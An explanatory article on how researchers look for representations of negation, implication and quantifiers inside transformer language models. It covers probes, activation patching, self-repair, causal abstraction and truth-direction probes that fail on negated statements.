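# Where language models represent negation, implication and quantification

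## Logical operators and where a transformer could hold them

A logical operator is an operation on truth values or sets, such as negation, conjunction or "all". English usually expresses these operations with short words such as "not", "and", "or", "if", "all", "some" and "no". Large language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the right next token often depends on one of these words. Models do not handle them reliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, investigate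 whether a model has an internal representation of negation or implication, and whether its answers depend on it.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the prompts "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the first, "Colosseum" and "country" each independently raise the score of "Italy", and the model can get the answer by adding the two contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) proposed this additive account of how models recall facts. In the second prompt, "mammal" is a good next word and "frog" is a bad one, but "not" by itself favours no particular answer, because it can go in front of almost any description.

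If every word in the prompt adds a fixed amount to the score of "frog" minus the score of "cow", no choice of amounts can make "not" work for both "amphibian" and "mammal". Without "not", the total has to be positive for "amphibian" and negative for "mammal". To reverse both answers, "not" would have to add a negative amount in "not an amphibian" and a positive amount in "not a mammal", which no fixed number can do. The effect of "not" therefore has to depend on the word it negates, and the model has to combine the two somewhere before the answer.

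*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports a related limit in the weights of very small models. If one component of a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores a three-word pattern as a product of two word-pair patterns. A second layer loosens this restriction because its components can use information the first layer has already combined.

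### The operators

For whole sentences, a truth table defines each operator by listing its output for every combination of inputs. With p and q standing for any two sentences:

| p | q | not p (negation) | p and q (conjunction) | p or q (disjunction) | if p then q (material conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
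| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The "or" here is inclusive, so it is true when both sentences are true. The last column fits English least well. It makes "If Paris is in Spain, then frogs are birds" true only because Paris is not in Spain, and few speakers would call that sentence true. A model trained on ordinary text may well have learned a different meaning of "if".

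The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes logical negation as an operator that switches a sentence between true and false and can apply to its own output, so that two negations cancel. English rarely puts negation in front of the whole sentence, as logic does. In the amphibian prompt, "not" applies to a description, and the matching operation takes the set of amphibians to its complement, everything that is not an amphibian. The same entry quotes an algebraic treatment by the linguists Edward Keenan and Leonard Faltz in which switching a truth value and taking a complement are the same function in two domains. Whether a neural network treats them as one function is an empirical question. The answer affects how far results from one kind of experiment apply to another, because some experiments ask for a truth value and others for a word.

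A complement is also different from an opposite. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" cannot both be true, but both can be false, whereas exactly one of "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is not wise" is true. A network that turned "not hot" into "cold" would be replacing a complement with an antonym. It would answer many test questions correctly, but it would wrongly treat lukewarm water as cold because it is not hot.

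Quantifiers relate two sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives the standard definitions, for sets A and B:

- "All A are B" is true when A ⊆ B, that is, when every member of A is in B.
- "Some A are B" is true when A ∩ B ≠ ∅, that is, when the two sets overlap.
- "No A are B" is true when A ∩ B = ∅, that is, when they share no member.

Swapping A and B never changes whether "some A are B" or "no A are B" is true, but it can change whether "all A are B" is true. All frogs are animals, but not all animals are frogs. When A is empty, "all A are B" is true on this definition, though Aristotle held that it implies at least one A exists. The operators can also be defined in terms of one another. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote "all A are B" as "for every x, if x is A then x is B", and "some A are B" as the denial that every A fails to be B. A system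 that handles "some" correctly may therefore have a separate operation for it or derive it from negation and "all".

When a sentence contains two operators, the order in which they apply matters. The scope of an operator is the part of the sentence to which it applies, and "All the boys didn't leave" has two readings that differ only in scope. The sentence means that not all the boys left if the negation applies to the whole sentence, and that every boy stayed if it applies only to "leave". If three of the four boys left, only the first reading is true. A detector that registered only the presence of "n't" would give the same output for both readings.

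### Word, operation and result

An experiment on negation may detect any of three things: the word "not", the operation of reversing a truth value, or the truth value of the finished sentence. These often occur together in test sentences, but they don't have to.

| Sentence | Contains "not"? | Negates something? | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frog is an amphibian. | no | no | true |
| A frog is not an amphibian. | yes | yes | false |
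| A frog is not a mammal. | yes | yes | true |
| A frog is a mammal. | no | no | false |
| A whale fails to qualify as a fish. | no | yes | true |
| The word "not" has three letters. | yes | no | true |
| It is not true that a frog is not an amphibian. | twice | twice | true |

A sentence can express negation without the word "not", as the whale sentence does, or contain the word without negating anything, as the sentence about three letters does. Negation is also separate from falsehood, since "A frog is a mammal" is false but contains no negation, and "A frog is not a mammal" is negated and true. The presence of "not" doesn't determine a sentence's truth value, because the word occurs in both true and false sentences. In the last row it occurs twice and leaves the truth value unchanged.

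Suppose a researcher collects true statements, inserts "not" into each, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The word "not", the operation of negation and falsehood always occur together in this data, so the classifier could score perfectly by detecting any one of them, and its accuracy would not reveal which. Adding false statements and their negations separates negation from falsehood, because negating a false statement makes a true one. Separating negation from the word "not" requires other wordings, and it is unclear which of those count as negative. Frege asked which of "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is mortal" and their negations are the negative thoughts, and he saw no need in logic for the distinction. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using only overt markers. Zhou and colleagues, for example, say they studied explicit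 indicators such as "not" and left out "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

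h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the stream as it enters the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds remains available to all later layers unless some component removes it.

The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. Only the heads move information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It applies a nonlinear function, so its output for two pieces of information together can differ from the sum of its outputs for each.

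This layout limits where the model could compute "not amphibian". Information only flows forwards through the text, so the vector at "animal", which precedes "not", cannot contain information about the negation. The vector at "amphibian" can, because a head may copy information about "not" to that position, where the MLPs then receive information about both words. Alternatively, the model may carry information about each word separately to the end of the prompt and combine it there. In both cases the model produces its answer at the final position, here the closing "a", where it multiplies the last vector by a matrix (the unembedding) to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues measure the model's preference between "mammal" and "frog" at this position.

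The final scores are always a sum of what the individual components write, for the amphibian prompt as well as the Colosseum one. This does not support the additive account, because a single term in the sum may depend on "not" and "amphibian" together. Elhage and colleagues show that in models without MLPs, the scores are a linear function of the tokens once the attention weights are fixed, so any such joint dependence must come through those weights. In full-size models, it can also come from the MLPs.

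The logit lens, one of two tools that researchers often use to inspect these vectors, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Barez and colleagues point out that intermediate vectors may not be in the format that the output layer uses, and that the listed tokens show what someone could recover from the vector, which may differ from what the model does with it. The lens is also less useful for logical operators themselves, because a pure "reverse this" instruction corresponds to no particular word. It works better on the products of negation, such as a vector that promotes "mammal".

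A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few directions at a time. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it after the texts that activate it most strongly. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A "negation feature" in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another.

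### Four claims about an operator

"The model represents negation" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the operator is readable, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can recover it. This is trivial at the word "not", because the vector there starts out as the embedding of "not". The probe's success is informative at other positions, or on wordings absent from its training data. Even then, as Barez and colleagues note, the information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the output.

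A second claim is that only some layers, positions or components carry the operator. A third is that the model uses the operator, and evidence for this has to come from intervention. Activation patching, for instance, replaces an activation with the one from a paired prompt. The answer should then change in the way the operator's definition implies.

The last claim is that the representation is stable, meaning that the model uses the same one for "not", "never" and "fails to", for sentences about frogs and about capitals, and for statements and questions. Barez and colleagues list stability and causal validity as separate dimensions for judging an interpretability finding, and a finding can have one without the other. For example, a direction might track negation across every paraphrase but have no effect on later layers, or a head might be necessary for one sentence template but play no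 role in any other. Logicians hold logical vocabulary to a comparable standard, expecting it to be topic-neutral. The truth of "all A are B" depends on how the two sets are related, regardless of what their members are.

The simplest candidate for a stable representation of negation is a fixed direction in the residual stream that appears whenever negation applies, whatever the wording, and is absent when "not" is only being quoted. It would be the same for true and false sentences. Adding it to an affirmative prompt would produce the answer to the negated prompt, and removing it would restore the original answer. Such a direction would only mark negation, and other components would have to read the marker and carry out the reversal, because adding a vector twice moves the activation twice as far, while negating a sentence twice restores its original meaning. To hold the operation itself,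 the network would need something like a reflection, which flips the activation along an axis from "false" to "true" and undoes itself when applied again.

The main alternative is that negation is spread across several components. On this view, one head moves information about "not", another shifts attention away from the original answer, some MLP neurons raise the scores of other candidates, and together these steps reverse the answer. Yoon and colleagues report evidence relevant to both views. In Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, they compared the residual stream at the final token with and without negation, across several question sets and four markers ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means"). The change had a similar direction across examples, with an average cosine similarity to the mean change of 0.853 at layer 22 (1 would mean identical directions). Subtracting the mean change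 around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

That makes a good candidate for a marker that is readable, located and at least partly used. Its stability was tested more narrowly, since all four wordings are overt negations, the analysis kept only examples in which the model had already switched to a suitable answer, and "What is not the capital of Spain?" asks for a different city, not a truth value. The same experiments also indicate that a compact marker and a dispersed operation can exist in one network. Hardly any of the effect passed directly from the negation word to the final token. It went first to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and reached the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. Many components then contributed, with the top-ranked 1 per cent of later MLP neurons (3,533 neurons) accounting for 39.7 per cent of the total attributed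 to neurons favouring the new answer.

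## How interventions test whether an operator is used

### What a probe can establish

Many studies of logical operators begin with a probe. The researcher labels the vectors from one layer and token position "negated" or "affirmative", trains the probe on them, and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest kind, checks whether a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold.

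If two sentences differ only by the word "not", a probe can be expected to tell their activations apart with near-perfect accuracy, because the network rarely discards a difference in its input entirely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer. Its activations therefore distinguish the two sentences even though it can't negate anything.

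A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries, and a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of that many vectors, even a random one. Testing on new sentences exposes much of this memorisation, but less of it when those sentences reuse the same nouns and templates. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure what remains. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares the two accuracies. For negation, one could toss a coin for each noun, so that every sentence about frogs is labelled 1 and every sentence about whales 0. If a probe scored 98 per cent on negation and 95 per cent on the random labels, its negation score would mostly reflect memorisation. If it scored only 55 per cent on the random labels, its negation score would mostly reflect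 information in the activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same logic to ablations in an image model.

A control task doesn't show whether a probe has found the operation of negation or only the word "not", because a detector for the word would pass easily. It also doesn't show that anything later in the network depends on the information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only the first. To test the other two, the researcher has to change the state and see how the model answers. If the model then answers as though the sentence contained a negation that isn't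 there, the state has misrepresented the sentence and the model has used that state.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes such a change by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the amphibian prompt they would go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the researcher saves its activations.
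2. In the corrupted run, it processes "An animal that is also an amphibian is a", and the researcher records the scores of the possible answers.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. Everything downstream then recomputes.

Replacing "not" with "also" instead of deleting it keeps the two prompts the same length, provided each word is one token, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researcher repeats the third run for each layer, position or component of interest.

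The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the score of "mammal" minus the score of "frog". To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean preference completely. The numbers in this example are invented:

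| Run | "mammal" | "frog" | Logit difference | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("not") | 14 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted ("also") | 11 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A restored | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted, with head B restored | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Restoring head A raises "mammal" and lowers "frog", as negation should. Head B's 0.4 is misleading because patching head B lowered both scores and left the model with no preference. This moves a negative difference towards zero, as a partial restoration would. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this error in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the individual scores as well.

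They still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. Each component adds to the scores, so its contribution to the difference is roughly the same whatever the other components do. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to one score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is cruder still, because head A would count as a complete success once "mammal" overtakes "frog", while a head with an effect of 0.3 would count as having no effect.

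How the prompt is corrupted also affects the result. Some studies add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the measured effect of the MLPs around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacing words instead.

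### Necessary and sufficient components

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The reverse procedure, noising, inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the original was necessary. The two can give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that combines two others, A and B, through a logic gate. Let A and B both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

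| Gate | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | 1 and 0 = 0, so nothing changes | 0 and 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks |
| C = A or B | 1 or 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns | 0 or 1 = 1, so nothing changes |

Denoising one component at a time would miss A and B in the first circuit, and noising one at a time would miss them in the second. Both methods find C.

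Combining "not" with "amphibian" may well resemble the first row. Suppose a head copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", and an MLP neuron there responds only when both are present. If the corrupted prompt changes both words, restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because the neuron's input still lacks "amphibian". If the corrupted prompt changes only "not", restoring the head's output is enough. The head has the same role in both cases, so whether it counts as sufficient depends on what the two prompts share.

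A late component can look sufficient to produce the answer because of what earlier components computed. An activation saved from the clean run already reflects the clean values of everything that fed into it, so restoring a late neuron's activation can bring back the answer without showing whether a particular earlier head contributed. Path patching separates these contributions by changing what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged.

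Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). All three methods test whether the activation is necessary for the answer, but they are imprecise. The activation at "amphibian" also contains information about animals, English and the grammar of the sentence, and losing any of it could change the answer. A patch from the "also" prompt leaves most of this information in place.

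### Self-repair

A component may matter even if ablating it has little effect, because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, and late MLPs, which had been lowering that answer's score, lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 per cent of the original contribution and compare it to an "or" gate, in which either of two components is enough.

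Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head's output is replaced on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found compensation across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied so much from one token to the next that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the rescaling step before the output, because removing a head tends to shrink the final vector and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

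*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes a simpler explanation. In this 2026 paper, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that nothing takes over after an ablation, because the later components were already opposing the earlier one and now have less to oppose. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false, and in each model identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values. On their scale λ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 halfway to its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and −1 at that opposite value. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component r fits a straight line:

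E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the earlier neuron, and γ_r is the strength of the coupling. If γ_r is negative, the component normally counteracts the neuron, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would give a line that was flat at first and then rose. Lines fitted to three values also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well.

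On the same scale, zero ablation can push a neuron's value well past the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −4. The researcher meant to remove the signal, but has pushed the value four times as far past the midpoint as swapping in the false statement's value would. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. They tested only one other task, in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law.

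Components also often oppose each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their additions. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, "not" was among the tokens with the most reversals, averaging more than 11 per occurrence. Numbers, punctuation and words such as "at" and "from" were on the same list, so this is not evidence that the model treats negation specially. But because of these reversals, a direction that a probe finds at "not" in one layer may be partly gone in the next.

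In research on operators, a large effect from removing a component is still informative, but a small effect doesn't rule the component out. Researchers can guard against false negatives by removing several components together, by restoring components as well as corrupting them, and by measuring how later components change their output.

### The contrast pair limits what patching can find

Patching can only reveal activations that differ between the two runs, so it misses any component that has the same activation in both, even if the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same phrase in Italian locates information about the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark.

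Patching activations at a logical operator cannot show whether a model uses the operator if the two prompts differ only after it. Take the prompt "The alarm sounds if the door and the window are open. The door is open. The window is open. Does the alarm sound?" Changing the last fact to "The window is shut" changes the answer from yes to no. But "and" comes before the changed word, and information in a transformer only flows forwards, so every activation at "and" is identical in the two runs. Patching there replaces a vector with an exact copy of itself, which has no effect whether or not the model relies on "and".

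Placing the rule after the facts would not solve this. The activations at "and" could then differ, but the difference would be in their information about the window. A positive effect would show that information about the fact passes through that position, but not what the operator does with it.

To study the operator, the researcher has to change it. Suppose the door is open and the window is shut, and the model is asked whether the door is open and the window is open. The answer is no, but replacing "and" with "or" in the question makes it yes, so the two prompts form a usable pair. If both are open, the answer is yes with either word. The clean and corrupted logit differences are then nearly equal, and the formula divides by the gap between them, which is close to zero.

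When an intervention changes the operator, the word, the operation and the truth value are again hard to separate. A patch between "A frog is an amphibian" and its negation may succeed because it transfers any of the three. A patch near the end of the prompt probably transfers the truth value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a finished hypothesis.

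### Reading a curve across layers

Researchers often patch the whole residual stream at one token position, layer by layer, and plot the effect. Parts of the curve follow from the architecture alone. A standard transformer, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, computes the next word from the vector at the final position only, and only attention moves information between positions. No attention remains after the last layer, so patching an earlier token there must have exactly zero effect on the answer.

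For the "not" and "also" prompts, the other end of the curve is equally predictable:

| Position patched | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "not" / "also" | 1 | 0 |
| Final "a" | 0 | 1 |

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the vector at "not" or "also", so restoring that vector recreates the clean run. The final "a" is the same word in both runs, so restoring its vector there changes nothing. After the last layer, the final vector alone determines the scores, so restoring it recovers the clean scores, and restoring the vector at "not" or "also" has no effect. An untrained network would give the same four values, as long as its scores for the two prompts differed.

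A curve that falls from 1 to 0 at "not" is therefore expected, as is a late rise to 1 at the end of the prompt. The informative results are the layers where these changes happen and the effects at the positions in between. If restoring "amphibian" in a middle layer recovers most of the effect, information about the negation has probably passed through that word. The effect at "not" can fall even while the model is still using the negation, because the model may already have copied the information to other positions, so that changing it at "not" makes no difference.

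### Testing for a variable inside the model

Patching whole vectors shows where a difference is located, but not what it represents. Researchers test what it represents using causal abstraction. They write down a small algorithm that the model might follow, then check whether changing part of the network has the same effects as changing a variable in the algorithm.

Take an algorithm for judging sentences such as "A frog is not a mammal". One Boolean variable, T, is 1 if the claim without its negation is true, and the other, N, is 1 if the sentence negates the claim. The algorithm answers "true" when exactly one of them is 1. Let the base sentence be "A frog is an amphibian" (T = 1, N = 0) and the source sentence "A frog is not a mammal" (T = 0, N = 1). Both are true. Copying variables from the source into the base gives these predictions:

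| Copied from the source | T | N | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | true |
| N | 1 | 1 | false |
| T | 0 | 0 | false |
| T and N | 0 | 1 | true |

The second row is a demanding test because the model answers "true" to both sentences on their own. If the researcher copies the part of the network that supposedly holds N, the answer should change to "false". A patch that copied only the model's answer to the source sentence would leave the answer at "true" and fail the test.

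Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions, over many pairs of sentences, in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, guessing scores 50 per cent. IIA also depends on which pairs are selected, because when base and source have the same value of N, copying N should change nothing, and a patch with no effect is scored as correct.

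A network need not keep N in neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it in a combination of directions. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k, and trains a rotation R of the vector space. Each intervention rotates the base and source vectors, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

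h_new = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base)

Training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, so that the model's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

An early test used a task with the same logical structure. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs match or both don't. The algorithm first computes a Boolean variable for whether each pair matches, then compares the two variables. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not find these variables in separate groups of neurons, but did find them after applying a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues replicated this in a small three-layer network, though the rotation worked much less reliably in the third layer than in the first two.

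High IIA means that the network and the algorithm respond alike to corresponding changes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing this requires that each variable has its own part of the network and that the correspondence holds for each part.

### Illusory subspaces

DAS searches a very large number of directions for one that produces the desired answers, and it may find one that the model never uses in this way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to subspace patching in a 2024 paper. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument, which needs only two directions. Activation along the first differs between the two kinds of input but has no influence on the output. Activation along the second is the same for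 every input but would influence the output if it changed.

Suppose the base vector is (−1, 0) and the source vector is (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the idle one and the second is the dormant one. Swapping either coordinate alone leaves the answer unchanged, but patching along the diagonal between the two axes changes it. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), and the patched vector is (0, 1). The answer changes because the dormant coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. The experiment only appears to have found the variable, because the patch used a difference in the idle coordinate, which does not affect the answer, to change the dormant coordinate, which does.

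Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that finding an idle component in a learned direction is not enough to dismiss a result as an illusion. A real representation in an early layer can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which both directions are active in normal operation but are unrelated. They searched Pythia-1B, a small research model, for a feature that should not exist, one that makes a verb plural when the subject is female, as in "The woman next to the counter are", and they found one. Their map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates, was barely more flexible than standard DAS. It had joined a direction that separates men from women to a direction that controls the verb's number. Plain rotations had a weaker effect in this experiment, but the researchers also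 prove that plain rotations can produce the same kind of false result under stricter conditions.

In a second, less obviously absurd case, the researchers looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the one that people carry from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64. Using their map, they found a two-dimensional subspace that controlled the tens digit as predicted, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They also moved the activation to points across this plane and recorded the answers. Normal inputs with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, normal inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

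The same thing could happen with negation. One direction might register the word "not" and another push the answer towards "false", and a learned map that joined them would behave like the variable N. Removing the subspace and checking whether ordinary performance drops is a useful test, but self-repair weakens it. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a small drop may mean that the subspace is irrelevant or that other components compensate for its loss.

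### When the map does the work

Rotations can only find variables that lie along straight directions, and networks may encode some information in more complicated ways. More flexible maps could find such information, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map the method is uninformative, because some map will match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations and that every answer is reachable from some activation in each layer. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, turning each pair of inputs into an activation that produces the required answer, so the logic is in the map and the network contributes little.

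Their experiments support this. They used a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly before and after that point. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them.

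Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They think such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives real control over the network's output, but that the algorithm may explain very little. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map. They add that the maps are hard to learn in practice. This was true for one algorithm in the equality task, where IIA stayed near 50 per cent, but flexible maps matched the other two algorithms almost perfectly.

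The point about prediction has better support. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A map that had memorised its training examples would fail like this, whereas a map that had found a variable the model uses for every name should work on new names too. The corresponding test for negation would be to train the map on sentences about animals that contain "not", apply it unchanged to sentences about capitals and to sentences with "never", and then repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

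## Negation and the representation of truth

Much of the evidence on negation comes from research on whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Several groups have reported a "truth direction" in the activations of some layer, along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. A linear probe can classify a new statement by how far along this direction its activation lies.

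A network trained to predict the next word has no obvious need for such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason it might develop. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, telling them apart helps predict the words that follow. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones.

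Negation is a hard test of the claim that language models represent truth because it separates truth from features that usually accompany it. "Paris is in France" is true and pairs two names that belong together. "Paris is not in France" pairs the same names but is negated and false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could score perfectly on them by detecting whether the names match, and the error would appear only on sentences with "not".

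### Probes that fail on negated statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements, nearly all affirmative, about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes also worked well on subjects left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

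| Test statements and training data | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, trained on other affirmative subjects | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, same training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. One candidate was "true and contains no negation". A detector for that property would call every negated sentence false and score about 50 per cent. A score of 37 per cent is lower, and reversing every answer would raise it to 63 per cent, so the probes were probably responding in part to whether the claim would be true without "not".

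They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises outputs of 0.5 for both sentences. A probe that detects truth satisfies both terms, but so does one that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent the latter by normalising the affirmative and negated activations separately. In LLaMA 30b, the probe still detected negation instead of truth. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy at telling true from false was 55 per cent.

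### City statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered with simpler data and three models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One dataset contained sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", and a second contained the same sentences with "not". The pair also separates truth from probability. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the log probability the 70B model gave it was 0.85 in the affirmative set but −0.63 in the negated set, since the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A single direction that separates true from false sentences in both sets therefore can't just track how probable the text is.

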